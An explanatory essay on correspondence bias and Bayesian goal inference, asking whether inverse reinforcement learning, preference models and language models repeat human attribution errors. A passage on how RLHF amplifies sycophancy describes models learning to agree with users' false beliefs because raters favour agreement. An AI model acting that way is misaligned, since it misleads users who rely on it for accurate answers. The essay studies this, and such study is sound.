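# Human errors in reading other people's goals, and whether value-learning AI repeats them

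## How people and machines infer goals from behaviour

Value inference means working out what someone wants or values from what they do, choose or say. People do it constantly and mostly without noticing. Since the 1960s, psychologists have argued that people also make systematic errors when they do it. Observers treat forced behaviour as a sign of character, overlook what else a person could have chosen, and focus on the most striking difference between two options. They see goals in accidents and habits, assume that others share their own wants, and mistake errors for preferences. Engineers now build machines to make the same kind of inference. Some robots learn a task by watching a person do it, and companies train language models on people's choices between answers. Whether these machines repeat the human errors is an open question, as is whether all of those errors are in fact errors.

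Walker, Smith and Vul (2022), in *Reconsidering the “Bias” in “The Correspondence Bias”*, start with a museum visitor who drops five dollars into a "pay what you can" jar. They ask how generous she is, and whether the answer changes if a stern docent (a museum guide) was watching. The visitor is the actor, and whoever judges her is the observer. Her generosity is a disposition, a trait of her own, while the docent is part of the situation, the outside influences on her. Generosity, pressure from the docent or a wish to impress a companion could each explain the five dollars. The donation alone does not show how much each cause contributed, and watching more donations may not help if the docent is always in the room.

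An assumption about how people behave lets the observer infer more. He can learn little about the donor's generosity from the donation if he believes that nearly everyone gives when a docent is watching, but a good deal if he thinks docents make hardly any difference. Ho and Griffiths (2021), in *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models*, call this kind of assumption a forward model. It predicts what a person will do from their beliefs, goals and desires. An inverse model infers the goal from the act.

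### Running a model of choice backwards

Bayes' rule turns a forward model round:

$$P(\text{goal} \mid \text{action, situation}) \propto P(\text{action} \mid \text{goal, situation}) \times P(\text{goal} \mid \text{situation})$$

The last term is the prior, which is how likely the observer thought each goal was before the actor did anything. The middle term is the forward model, which gives the probability of the action if the actor had a particular goal. For each candidate goal, the observer multiplies this probability by the prior, then rescales the results so that they sum to one. *Satisficing Mentalizing* (2019) gives the rule in this form for mental states in general and bases it on a "principle of rationality", the assumption that agents act to get the most of what they want. Without some such assumption, an act would have endless possible explanations and the observer would have no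 way to choose between them.

Taken strictly, the premise is brittle. An observer who thinks that people always pick the best option must conclude, from one slip of the hand, that the actor's real preference is impossible. Researchers therefore commonly use a softer version and treat the actor as Boltzmann-rational, which means that better options are likelier but not certain:

$$P(\text{choose } i) = \frac{e^{\beta U_i}}{\sum_k e^{\beta U_k}}$$

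Here $U_i$ is the reward, or utility, of option $i$, and the sum runs over the choice set, the options the actor could in fact have chosen. The parameter $\beta$ measures how reliably the actor chooses the better option. At $\beta = 0$ she picks at random, and when $\beta$ is large she picks the best option nearly every time.

Suppose Mia takes an apple when she could have had a biscuit. Before she chooses, the observer assigns probability 0.5 to her valuing the apple one unit above the biscuit, and 0.5 to the reverse. With $\beta = 1$, someone who prefers apples takes the apple with probability $e/(e+1)$, about 0.73, and someone who prefers biscuits takes it with probability 0.27. Since the priors are equal, Bayes' rule gives a probability of 0.73 that Mia prefers apples. If she makes the same choice the next day, the probability rises to 0.88.

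The same behaviour can support different conclusions under different assumptions. If the observer assumes $\beta = 3$, seeing the person take a single apple is enough to put the probability that they prefer apples at 0.95. If the observer assumes $\beta = 1$ but starts out believing that four in five people prefer biscuits, the same choice brings that probability only to 0.40. If the observer assumes there was no biscuit in the bowl, they learn nothing, because both kinds of people would certainly take the apple. All these observers calculate correctly from different assumptions. When an observer's forward model does not match how the behaviour came about, the model is misspecified, and using Bayes' rule correctly will not fix it.

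The Boltzmann formula is itself a simplification. *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes it as one of the simplest departures from full rationality, but notes that researchers have used it to model behaviour ranging from betting to how people look at adverts. There is also a theoretical case for it. If an agent starts with no preference among actions and can spend only limited effort finding out which are most rewarding, it does best by choosing this way, where $\beta$ measures the effort.

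### What machine observers take in and give out

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the most literal machine version of inferring goals from behaviour. An IRL algorithm takes a description of an environment and a record of what somebody did there, and produces a reward function, a numerical description of how good each outcome is for the actor. Ho and Griffiths describe an experiment in which people crossed a grid of coloured tiles to reach a goal worth ten points, and lost two points for each tile of certain colours they stepped on. The experimenters told participants which colours were safe, but the algorithm had to estimate each colour's value from their paths. Its estimates were better when the experimenters had asked participants to show an onlooker where the points were than when they had asked them only to do the task. The rewards were the same both times, so how much the algorithm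 could recover depended on what the participants were trying to do.

A preference model takes in comparisons instead of paths. Someone reads a prompt $x$ and two possible answers, $y$ and $y'$, and marks the better one. After training on many such marks, the model gives out a score $r$ for any answer. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry formula:

$$P(y \succ y') = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

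This is the Boltzmann formula with two options and $\beta = 1$. A lead of one point gives a probability of 0.73, as it did for Mia's apple. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, note that the formula underpins reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train a language model to produce answers that the preference model scores highly. They also explain that the inversion is hard because two answers may differ in thousands of ways, and the rater's mark records only which one the rater preferred. A person who hears that a student chose Brown University over Penn State thinks of small classes rather than Brown's earlier place in the alphabet. The standard preference model starts with no information about which differences matter.

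People can also ask a language model about a person. The model reads a written description and answers in words, for instance that the person is probably generous, but it doesn't output a reward function. Nobody programmed a forward model into it. If it has one, it acquired it in training, and researchers have to reconstruct it from the model's answers.

Some researchers have returned to a Bayesian structure. In *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human--Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026), a robot and a person build something together, but the robot does not know the person's goal. A language model generates the moves the person would plausibly make under each candidate goal, then compares them with the moves the person made. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) describes a similar method for guessing someone's taste in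 restaurants, in which the language model proposes both the possible preferences and the likely actions under each.

### Whether people invert a model of choice

People might not model the person choosing at all. An older idea in social psychology is that observers rely on cues, such as whether the chosen option was the only one with a certain feature. In *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making*, Jern, Lucas and Kemp (2017) compared this idea with the view that observers do model the chooser.

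The researchers gave 85 students at Carnegie Mellon University a set of 47 cards. Each card showed a person's choice among one to five bags of candy, and the chosen bag always contained candy X. The students ranked the cards by how strongly each choice suggested a liking for X. Choosing a bag with only X over four other bags with one candy each is strong evidence. Choosing a bag with X and three other candies over a bag with one candy is hardly any evidence, because almost anyone would do that. About half of the students saw choices among electric shocks instead, and ranked the cards by how strongly each choice suggested a tolerance for shock X.

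Jern and colleagues compared the students with a model that used the Boltzmann formula with $\beta = 1$ to infer utilities from choices. The model took the utility of a bag to be the sum of the utilities of the candies in it. In their worked example, a candy is worth either 1 or 2, and the prior probability of 2 is 0.4. If someone picks X over A and B, the probability that X is worth 2 rises to 0.56. If someone picks a bag of A and X over a bag of B and X, it stays at 0.4, because both bags contain X.

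For candies, the model's order matched the students' average order very closely, with a rank correlation of 0.98, where 1 would mean the same order throughout. For shocks, the correlation was 0.90. Neither part of Bayes' rule fit the candy rankings as well on its own. The correlation was −0.51 when the researchers ranked the cards only by how probable the choice would be for someone whose favourite was X, and 0.74 when they ranked them only by how surprising the choice was overall. The students visibly departed from the full model in one sensible way. They ranked cards with a single bag below cards with X in every bag, although the two are equally uninformative, perhaps because a single bag obviously involved no choice.

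The cue theory initially did less well. Jern and colleagues listed ten cues, fitted weights to most of the cards and tested the result on the rest. The average correlation was 0.77 for candies and 0.69 for shocks, against 0.98 and 0.90 for the inverse model, which had no fitted weights. A fitting method that favours few cues and small weights raised the cue theory's correlations to 0.85 and 0.88, nearly matching the inverse model for shocks. In the shock condition, a single cue also described 21 of 39 students better than the inverse model did, though not the same cue for all of them. The candy result is strong evidence for inversion, but the shock result suggests that many people use shortcuts when the problem is harder.

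A further experiment tested whether observers expect other people's choices to be noisy, as the formula assumes. If observers expected others to maximise perfectly, they would learn no more from seeing someone make the same choice several times than from seeing it once. Thirty online participants judged eight pairs of choices for which a perfect-maximiser model predicts a tie. In all eight, they leaned on average towards the choice that the noisy model favours. It is unclear which noisy model people have in mind, because two other common choice formulas fitted the candy rankings almost as well (0.97 and 0.96).

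The cards also made the observer's task easier, because they showed every option and included no one who might influence the choice. The choices on the cards weren't made by real people, so the study could show that students reason much as the model does, but not that they infer people's goals correctly.

In the spring of 2024, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, gave the same 47 choices to language models that are now long out of date. They described the choices in words and, for each of the 1,081 possible pairs, asked which choice was the stronger sign of a preference for X. When GPT-4o, then a leading model, reasoned step by step, its ranking correlated 0.97 with the students' for candies and 0.87 for shocks. Without that reasoning, the correlations were 0.65 and 0.51. For shocks, GPT-4o's ranking was closer to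 the students' than to the inverse model's, with which it correlated at most 0.74. So where people departed from the Bayesian answer, GPT-4o tended to depart from it in the same way. Liu and colleagues suggest shared shortcuts as a possible reason.

### Three meanings of "error"

An observer can be wrong about the museum visitor in more than one sense, and some of the disagreement about human biases comes from confusing those senses.

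The simplest error is being wrong about the actor, as when the observer calls the visitor generous but she is mean. Jennings (2010), in *Determining the Internal Consistency of Attitude Attributions*, calls this a lack of external validity. To detect it, a researcher needs independent evidence about the actor, such as what she reports about herself. But a wrong answer does not prove that the reasoning was faulty. An observer who puts the chance that Mia prefers apples at 0.73 may have reasoned correctly, and he will still be wrong in about 27 of every 100 such cases.

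Jennings contrasts this with internal consistency, which means that a judgment fits the observer's own beliefs. An observer who believes that every visitor donates when the docent is watching contradicts himself if he concludes from a watched donation that the visitor is unusually generous, even if she turns out to be a philanthropist. An observer can also reason correctly from false beliefs about how much influence docents have. Jennings thinks something like this happens when people judge others' attitudes, with conclusions that are probably wrong about the actors but may follow from the observers' beliefs. If so, researchers should look for the fault in those beliefs rather than in the reasoning.

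Walker and colleagues propose instead comparing a judgment with that of an unbiased observer who has the same information. This ideal observer uses Bayes' rule and a correct forward model. An error, in this sense, is a judgment that differs from the ideal observer's, whether or not it is true of the actor. To apply this standard, someone has to know the correct forward model. Nobody quite knows it for real museum visitors, but in a simulated world the experimenter does, because they wrote it.

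### How a machine could come to share a human error

A machine can give the same wrong answer as a person without getting it from people. When it does get the error from people, how that happens depends a good deal on the kind of machine.

In IRL, the most obvious source of error is the designer, who has to specify a forward model and may well choose the one that people use on each other. Ho and Griffiths observe that systems that interact with people are commonly built on the assumption that humans are rational, with some allowance for randomness, and that this is false as a description of people. Jern and colleagues give an example of the harm a convenient formula can do. A commuter finds driving and the red bus equally attractive, so she drives half the time. The bus company then adds a blue bus that differs only in colour. She still drives half the time, but the Boltzmann formula now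 includes three equal options and predicts that she will drive one third of the time. When the formula is used to infer her preferences, the same drive to work therefore becomes stronger evidence that she loves driving. More data about the commuter would not correct this mistake, because it comes from the formula.

A language model could instead pick up an error from human writing. If people habitually explain behaviour by character, their novels, news reports and forum posts will contain such explanations, and a model that learns to predict this text may learn the habit. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) offer some support in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*. They swapped the instruction data between two small open models, then measured 32 cognitive biases. Instruction data are the example tasks and answers on which developers train a model after pretraining, its long first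 phase of learning from text. Models with the same pretraining resembled each other more than models with the same instruction data did. On a standard index of how well groups separate, grouping by pretraining scored 0.104 and grouping by instruction data scored 0.028. Two other pairs of model and data showed the same pattern.

That traces the biases to pretraining, but not necessarily to human error, because the two models differed in design as well as in training text. These models do seem to have acquired biases from text, but not all of the 32 biases appeared. One that did not was the fundamental attribution error, the habit of explaining other people's behaviour by their traits rather than their circumstances. Its average scores were between −0.01 and 0.03 on a scale from −1 to 1.

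The remaining route runs from human raters through the preference model. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out how this happens for sycophancy, the tendency of a language model to agree with a user's false belief. If raters favour answers that agree with the user, the learned reward will too. Training then multiplies the probability of each answer by $e^{\beta r}$ and rescales, where $r$ is the learned reward and $\beta$ now stands for how hard the developers push towards high reward. If a model agrees with a false belief half the time before this training, and agreeing answers score one point higher than corrections, it will agree 73 per cent of the time at $\beta = 1$ and 95 per cent at $\beta = 3$. A modest bias among the raters can thus become a strong one in the model. The effect nearly vanishes if the model hardly ever agreed to begin with,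 because training then has little to amplify.

The tilt among raters has been observed in practice. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) recounts an analysis of existing preference data by Sharma and colleagues, who found that responses matching a user's views were more likely to be preferred. Shapira and colleagues found in their own computations that rewards often favoured agreement, and that the models' behaviour shifted accordingly. These findings concern agreement with users, and extending them to misread motives requires a short inference. A rater who is convinced that the watched visitor is generous will tend to prefer the answer that calls her generous, and the reward is calculated the same way whatever the rater is wrong about.

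## Assigned essays: treating forced behaviour as a sign of attitude

Observers tend to conclude that a person who does something on instruction wanted to do it, even though she may not have. Psychologists call this correspondence bias, because the observer infers a disposition that corresponds to the behaviour when the situation largely explains it. In 1990 Edward Jones, who helped to discover it, called it "a candidate for the most robust and repeatable finding in social psychology", but there is much less agreement about whether it is a mistake.

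### The Castro essays

In *The Attribution of Attitudes* (1967), Jones and Victor Harris gave American students a short essay about Fidel Castro's Cuba, supposedly by a classmate. Some essays supported Castro and others opposed him. The researchers told some students that the author had chosen the side, and others that an instructor had assigned it. Each student then answered ten questions about what the author really thought. The answers added up to a score from 10 (most opposed to Castro) to 70 (most supportive).

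Castro was a suitable topic because few Americans supported him. A reader who disregarded an assigned essay would have only her beliefs about students in general to go on, so she would rate the writer's support for Castro equally low whichever side the essay took. Jones and Harris expected roughly this result.

When readers believed the author had chosen the side, they scored the pro-Castro author at 59.6 on average and the anti-Castro author at 17.4, a gap of 42 points. When they believed an instructor had assigned it, the scores were 44.1 and 22.9, which halved the gap to 21. Readers still placed the author of an assigned pro-Castro essay above the midpoint of the scale, even though hardly anyone in the country held that opinion.

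### The quiz game

Lee Ross, Teresa Amabile and Julia Steinmetz (1977) found a similar pattern with knowledge in place of attitudes. In *Social Roles, Social Control, and Biases in Social-Perception Processes*, they randomly assigned Stanford students to be questioner or contestant in a quiz. The questioner wrote ten hard questions from their own knowledge, and the contestant answered about four correctly. Everyone present knew how the game worked. It favoured the questioner, who chose the subjects and never had to reveal a gap in their own knowledge.

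Observers nevertheless rated the questioner's general knowledge at about 82 on a 100-point scale and the contestant's at about 49. The contestants made the same mistake, rating the questioner at 67 and themselves at 41. Only the questioners saw little difference, rating themselves at 54 and the contestant at 51, presumably because they knew how much they had left out.

### Replications and other cultures

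Many later experiments repeated the essay result with other topics and other kinds of behaviour. In Jennings's own experiment, 246 people read an essay for or against the death penalty and learned that the author's position had been assigned at random. Their estimates of the author's attitude still differed by 1.9 points between the two essays, on a scale from −4 to 4.

Some participants in that experiment believed, despite what they had read, that the author had some control over the assignment, and they inferred a stronger attitude (1.21 points in the essay's direction, against 0.73 for the rest). This inference is sensible, because an instructor who lets students influence the assignment will tend to give pro-Castro essays to Castro's supporters. An experiment that doesn't make clear that the assignment ignored the author's views partly measures this belief. But the bias remained among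 people who had understood the assignment, so the misunderstanding can't account for all of it.

The evidence is mixed on whether the bias is a Western habit. Incheol Choi and Richard Nisbett (1998) found that Koreans and Americans made much the same inference about a writer's attitude from an assigned essay. Having to write such an essay themselves first weakened the inference among Koreans but not among Americans. Douglas Krull and colleagues (1999) found no cultural difference, while Yuri Miyamoto and Shinobu Kitayama (2002) found a weaker bias in Japan than in the United States.

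The effect can be weaker in one group even if that group reasons no better about situations. Jennings and Kaiping Peng showed that two groups can make the same allowance for an essay being assigned and still give different answers, if they start with different beliefs about how many people hold each opinion. If nearly everyone in a country is thought to agree on an issue, a single essay changes a reader's judgement of the writer's opinion less. Jennings and Peng guessed the beliefs they put into their model for Japan and America, so this is only a possible explanation of Miyamoto and Kitayama's result.

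### Why observers might do this

The best-known explanation comes from Ross (1977), who argued that people have a wrong theory of behaviour, in which character is a strong cause and circumstances are a weak one. Ross called this the fundamental attribution error. Many writers now use that name for the bias itself, although it properly refers to one explanation of it. In terms of a forward model, Ross's observer includes the situation but gives it too little weight.

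Jones (1979) suggested instead that observers take the behaviour at face value, then adjust for the situation but stop too soon. If adjusting takes effort, distracted people should do less of it. Daniel Gilbert, Brett Pelham and Douglas Krull (1988) tested this with a silent film of a nervous woman. They told some viewers that she was discussing embarrassing topics, and others that the topics were dull. Viewers with nothing else to do made allowance for the embarrassing topics. Viewers who had to memorise the topics while watching made less allowance, even though the topics they were rehearsing explained her nerves.

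In *The Correspondence Bias* (1995), Gilbert and Patrick Malone argued that the bias has several causes. An observer may be unaware of the situation, have unrealistic expectations of how people behave in it, or misread the behaviour itself. Melvin Snyder and Arthur Frankel (1976) had found that observers watching the same behaviour judged a woman to be a more anxious person when they thought she was talking about sex rather than politics. Knowing about the situation made the bias worse here, probably because viewers who expected anxiety took ambiguous fidgeting for anxiety, and then did not allow enough for the topic.

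These causes would need different repairs. An observer who doesn't know about the docent needs more information, one who underrates the docent's influence needs a better forward model, and a distracted one needs time.

### Whether the readers made a mistake

Jones and Harris assumed that an assigned essay gives the reader no information about the writer's attitude. That would be right if instructions completely determined what people wrote. Walker and colleagues argue that most research on the bias has treated the situation as either having no influence on behaviour or determining it completely. Real instructions influence people without fully determining what they do. When Steven Sherman (1980) instructed university students to write in favour of a controversial school policy, fewer than 70 per cent complied.

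Readers should only partly discount an assigned essay as evidence of its author's attitude if some people who disagree with it would have refused to write it. Michael Morris and Richard Larrick (1995) worked out the mathematics in *When One Cause Casts Doubt on Another*. Suppose a reader thinks that one classmate in five supports Castro, and that every supporter would write a pro-Castro essay on request. If every opponent would write it too, the probability that the author is a supporter stays at 0.20. It rises to 0.23 if 85 per cent of opponents would write the essay, and to 0.27 if only 67 per cent would.

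Morris and Larrick also repeated the Castro experiment and asked participants to estimate the relevant probabilities, such as the chance that an opponent of Castro would write the essay if told to. On average, participants expected 85 per cent compliance. Their conclusions about the essay's author were consistent with their estimates.

In 1971, Jones and his colleagues conceded that inferring a writer's attitude from an assigned essay is clearly wrong only if everyone in the writer's situation would comply.

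The steps in the example, from 0.20 to 0.23 or 0.27, are small. They justify readers moving a little in the essay's direction, but perhaps not as far as Jones and Harris's readers did. Walker and colleagues extend the argument to attitudes of every strength, from mild to fervent. They assume that someone with no view either way would write the assigned essay 88 per cent of the time, and that attitudes to Castro vary widely around neutral, with a standard deviation of 2.5 on the log-odds scale explained below. With these values, their formula gives the ideal observer's scores in the table.

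| Essay | Jones and Harris's readers | Ideal observer |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen, pro-Castro | 59.6 | 60.2 |
| Chosen, anti-Castro | 17.4 | 19.8 |
| Assigned, pro-Castro | 44.1 | 52.4 |
| Assigned, anti-Castro | 22.9 | 27.6 |

For assigned essays, the ideal observer's gap is 25 points and the readers' was 21, so on these assumptions the readers discounted the assignment slightly more than they should have. If attitudes varied much less, with a standard deviation of 1, the ideal gap would be only 4 points. But such an observer would also learn little from freely chosen essays, separating their writers by about 12 points where the readers separated them by 42. A wide spread is therefore the more natural assumption for these readers. Walker and colleagues claim that partial discounting appears for almost any sensible values and disappears only when compliance exceeds about 98 per cent, but they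 do not claim a numerical fit.

The table also shows a weakness. The model starts from a population that is neutral on average, which 1960s America was not. Jennings built a similar model with a more realistic starting point, in which very few people support Castro. The author in this model compromises between her own attitude $a$ and the position $p$ that someone has asked her to take:

$$\text{expected essay} = a(1-c) + pc$$

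Here $c$ is the strength of the constraint, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). With attitudes on a scale from −4 to 4, an author at −2 who is asked for an essay at +2 will aim for a neutral one if $c$ is 0.5. Jennings closely matched all four of Jones and Harris's averages by setting $c$ to 0 for chosen essays and 0.6 for assigned ones. The match is impressive given that only one number changed, but Jennings picked 0.6 because it fits, and nobody had measured how strong the readers thought the constraint was.

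Better evidence for the rational account comes from results that a simple bias would not produce. In another 1971 experiment, Jones and colleagues gave readers weak and strong essays about legalising marijuana. When the essay was weak and readers thought the author had to argue for legalisation, they concluded that the author was against it. People read a lukewarm letter of recommendation the same way. An observer who took the essay at face value and adjusted too little would have inferred mild support. In Jennings's model, the reversal depends on how strong the constraint is. Suppose an author is asked for an essay at −2 and writes one at −1. Under a weak constraint ($c = 0.25$), the inferred attitude is −0.56, on the same side as the essay. Under a strong one ($c = 0.75$), it is +0.72, because only someone who disagreed would fall so far short under such pressure. Arthur Miller (1974) did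 not find the reversal, but he used essays that were not as weak, and the model predicts no reversal for those.

George Quattrone (1982) reversed the experiment and got the result that is hardest to square with Ross's explanation. Readers again saw an essay about marijuana, but Quattrone told them the author's attitude and asked how much pressure the author had been under. If people habitually credit character and neglect circumstances, they should see no need to infer pressure when an author who favours legalisation argues for it. Readers inferred pressure anyway, though less than when the author had no opinion. Walker and colleagues point out that an ideal observer does the same. An attitude does not fully determine what someone writes, so the essay is still some evidence of pressure. Quattrone's result counts heavily against the idea that people simply undervalue situations, but it does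 not rule out every kind of bias. People might start from whichever cause the researcher asks about and adjust too little for the other.

The opposing evidence is about whether observers judge attitudes correctly. Glenn Reeder, Garth Fletcher and Kenneth Furman (1989) used essays that other participants had really written under instruction, so they could ask the writers what they thought. Observers placed the writers' attitudes closer to the essays than the writers did themselves. A single wrong guess would prove little, as with Mia and her apple. But an ideal observer overestimates some writers and underestimates others, so her mistakes cancel out over many writers. If the writers reported their attitudes honestly, mistakes that consistently lean towards the essay mean that the observers held a wrong belief, perhaps about how readily people comply.

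The observers in the quiz game fail the same test. The researchers assigned the roles at random, so on average questioners know no more than contestants. Some questioners will ask unusually impressive questions and deserve a high rating, but the average rating should be about the same for both roles. Observers instead gave questioners an average of 82 and contestants 49. Walker and colleagues leave out the quiz game because their model handles one actor at a time. They also leave out the studies of distracted observers, whose answers changed although their information about the situation did not.

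Both sides can therefore be right about different things. Readers aren't wrong to infer something about a writer from an assigned essay, and their reasoning seems sound given what they believe. But their beliefs about situations can be wrong, and then sound reasoning leads to wrong conclusions about people. These beliefs aren't always wrong. In an experiment by Walker and Vul (2021), one group estimated how many people could toss a coin from five feet away into various containers, from a shot glass to a paddling pool. Another group judged the skill of people who hit or missed. The second group's judgments matched what an ideal observer would conclude from the first group's estimates. People may understand this situation better because most have thrown things at targets, while few have had to write essays in favour of Castro.

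### The donation jar

A machine that infers goals depends on its forward model in the same way, and the museum visitor shows how much can go wrong. Walker and colleagues let situation and disposition add up:

$$\log\frac{a}{1-a} = s + d$$

The left-hand side is the log-odds of giving, where $a$ is the probability that the visitor gives, $d$ is the visitor's generosity and $s$ is the pressure from the situation. A value of zero for $d$ or $s$ means no push towards or away from giving. The equation is the Boltzmann formula for two options with $\beta = 1$, where $s + d$ is the advantage of giving over not giving. With no docent present, $s = 0$, so a visitor with $d = 1$ gives 73 per cent of the time.

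Suppose that every visitor has a disposition of 1 and that a watching docent adds 1.5. The log-odds of giving are then 2.5, and about 92 per cent of watched visitors give. An IRL algorithm that learns from records that omit the docent can attribute the donations only to disposition, so it infers a disposition of about 2.5. It will predict that 92 per cent of visitors give when nobody is watching, but the true figure is 73 per cent. If an assistant used this estimate to donate on visitors' behalf at an unattended jar, then in about 19 of every 100 visits it would give money that the visitor would have kept.

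As with the commuter and the two buses, more data would not help. After watching 1,000 visits, the algorithm would have a 95 per cent interval for the disposition of about 2.3 to 2.7, well above the true value of 1.

The algorithm needs the size of the docent's effect as well as a record of her presence. If she watched every visit, the records only show that $s + d$ is 2.5. A disposition of 1 with pressure of 1.5 fits them, and so does a disposition of −1 with pressure of 3.5. The algorithm can separate the two if some visits took place without her. The log-odds in those visits are 1, which is the disposition, and the remaining 1.5 is the docent's effect. Without such visits, somebody has to supply a value for her effect, and any error in that value produces an equal and opposite error in the estimated disposition.

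| What the algorithm has and assumes | Inferred disposition | Predicted giving with no docent |
|---|---|---|
| Docent recorded; watched and unwatched visits | 1.0 | 73% |
| Docent not recorded; all visits watched | 2.5 | 92% |
| Docent not recorded; half of visits watched | 1.6 | 83% |
| Docent recorded, all visits watched; effect assumed to be 0.5 | 2.0 | 88% |
| Docent recorded, all visits watched; effect assumed to be 3 | −0.5 | 38% |

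IRL thus avoids the error when the records include the situation and the forward model has a term for it of about the right size. The algorithm that assumes an effect of 0.5 corrects too little for the docent, which is the mistake that Ross attributed to people. The one that assumes an effect of 3 corrects too much and infers that generous visitors are mean. An algorithm with no record of the docent does worse than Jones and Harris's readers, who halved their inference when they learned that the essays were assigned. This algorithm does not discount at all, so the argument that partial discounting is rational does not apply to it.

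The line between situation and disposition is partly a matter of wording. John Sabini and colleagues (2001) argued that someone who writes an essay to please the experimenter is also acting on a disposition, the wish to please. A designer could likewise leave $s$ out and give the reward function a term for avoiding a docent's disapproval. The arithmetic and the predictions would be the same, as long as the term drops out when the docent leaves the room.

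Preference models have a similar problem when raters follow instructions. If a company tells its raters to prefer short answers, their choices will favour short answers whether or not they like them. The standard formula relating scores to choices has no term for the instruction, so the model learns to score short answers higher. This does no harm if the company only wants its rules followed, but it misleads anyone who takes the score as a record of what people like.

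### Tests on language models

A language-model version of the Castro experiment would need behaviour the actor was not free to avoid, a question about the actor's attitude, and a standard for the right answer. Six studies of attribution in language models, published between 2024 and 2026, each lack at least one of these. Several use terms from the classic research to describe something else.

The clearest case is a direct test of the fundamental attribution error. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024) tested 20 models for 30 biases, including this one, with 1,000 test cases per bias. Each test case for this error described a controversial action and offered the model two explanations, one based on character and one on circumstances. The model played the person who had acted in one version and an onlooker in the other. A model scores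 1, the maximum, if it attributes the action to circumstances when playing the person who acted and to character when playing the onlooker. Random answers average 0, and GPT-4o scored 0.18.

This score measures how much a model's explanations differ between two roles, a difference psychologists call actor–observer asymmetry. It measures correspondence bias poorly, because a model that always attributed behaviour to character, in both roles, would score 0. There is also no fact about which explanation is correct.

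Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Actor-Observer Asymmetry in Agents via Dialectical Alignment*, also compared roles, but reported the consistent answers as well. They told GPT-5.1 to write 200 records of failed tasks and leave the cause open. For instance, a program might have timed out because of a slow server or careless settings. Each model judged every record twice, once as the agent that had failed and once as an outside auditor, and had to choose between an internal and an external cause.

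Qwen3-4B, a small open model, made the expected switch in 29 of the 100 cases where an AI agent had worked for a human, blaming circumstances when it answered as the agent and the agent's own failings when it answered as the auditor. It did the reverse in only 4, so random inconsistency cannot explain the pattern. GPT-5.1 made the expected switch in 5 of these cases and the reverse in 1. The expected switch was more common in the 100 cases where one AI agent had worked for another, with GPT-5.1 making it in 23 and DeepSeek-V3.2 in 31.

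When the other party was a human user, GPT-5.1 was consistent because it blamed internal causes, meaning the agent itself, in both roles in 94 of 100 cases, although the cases were meant to support either verdict. That number fell to 42 when the other party was a second AI agent, and in 32 cases GPT-5.1 blamed external causes in both roles. A reluctance to blame human users would explain this difference better than a general neglect of situations.

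Li and colleagues then turned to failures with a known cause. In these tasks, one step fetches documents or database tables, and a second step uses them to answer a question. A wrong answer counts as an external failure if the first step missed something essential, because the second step then cannot succeed, and as an internal failure if the material was complete. This is closer to the essay experiments, since the agent in the second step is sometimes truly constrained. The open model QwQ-32B gave the correct diagnosis 53 per cent of the time on financial questions and 34 per cent on database queries. A version of the much smaller Qwen3-4B, trained on the same kinds of task, reached 71 and 61 per cent. These are overall accuracies, so they do not show whether the errors lean towards blaming the agent. The models also had to identify only the cause of a failure, not what the agent wanted.

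*Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (Wu and Dreher, 2026) compares how five models and two groups of people judged the same story, which the people had judged first. In it, a physician discovers fraudulent billing and either keeps silent or reports it to the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. The models and the people rated the physician's motives and moral character on six-point scales. Both rated the physician's character higher after a report than after silence, but they explained the report by different motives. In the smaller human group, of 125 people, ratings of the physician's wish to help others were almost the same whether or not the physician reported the fraud (a difference of −0.01). In the models, reporting raised these ratings by between 0.65 points, for Llama-3.1-8B, and 3.52 points, for gpt-oss-120b. People also suspected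 more hostility towards a colleague when the physician reported the fraud, by 0.66 points, while the models' ratings of hostility changed by between −0.38 and 0.49.

So the models were more likely than people to infer a helpful motive from a helpful act. This resembles correspondence bias, but the physician was free to keep silent, so the models did not ignore a constraint. The physician is also fictional and has no known motives, so the people may have been too suspicious rather than the models too charitable.

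*Talent or Luck?* (Raj, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models treat social groups unequally. Its prompts describe a success or a failure, such as winning a mathematics competition, and vary the person's gender, race, religion or nationality. The model chooses effort, ability, task difficulty or luck as the explanation. Aya-Expanse-8B leaned towards difficulty and luck, while Qwen-32B and Llama-3.3-70B relied most on effort, and the answers shifted with the person's identity. That shift is a problem in itself, but the overall lean towards effort or luck reveals little about correspondence bias, because the prompts don't say how hard the task was. Raj and colleagues note that there is no correct answer to compare with.

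A more practical study, *Debiasing Large Language Models toward Social Factors in Online Behavior Analytics* (2026), had Llama3, Mistral and Gemma classify social-media messages, partly for use in disaster management. It reports attribution biases in all three models. Adding the user's goal and the message's context to the prompt reduced the bias and improved the classifications. This is consistent with the donation-jar calculation, in which the algorithm also needed a record of the situation. However, the models were classifying messages, not judging the attitude behind forced behaviour.

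*Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (Yu, Kong and colleagues, 2026) tests models directly on coercion. Yu and colleagues wrote scenarios in which people act freely or under orders, and added others based on real stories from an online forum. In one scenario, a general lets a platoon leader choose which of two buildings to shell, and a soldier carries out the order although he knows workers are inside. The model rates how responsible each person is, and how much blame each deserves, on a four-step scale from "no" to "high". Two psychology experts supplied the reference answers, and only the 7,639 questions on which both experts agreed were kept. The best of the 32 models, Grok-4.3, matched the experts on 58 per cent of these.

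This score is well above the 25 per cent that random guessing would achieve, but it measures agreement with experts about blame. A model can rate the soldier as blameless and still infer that he wanted to shell the building. An overall score also does not show whether disagreements with the experts come from treating forced acts as free.

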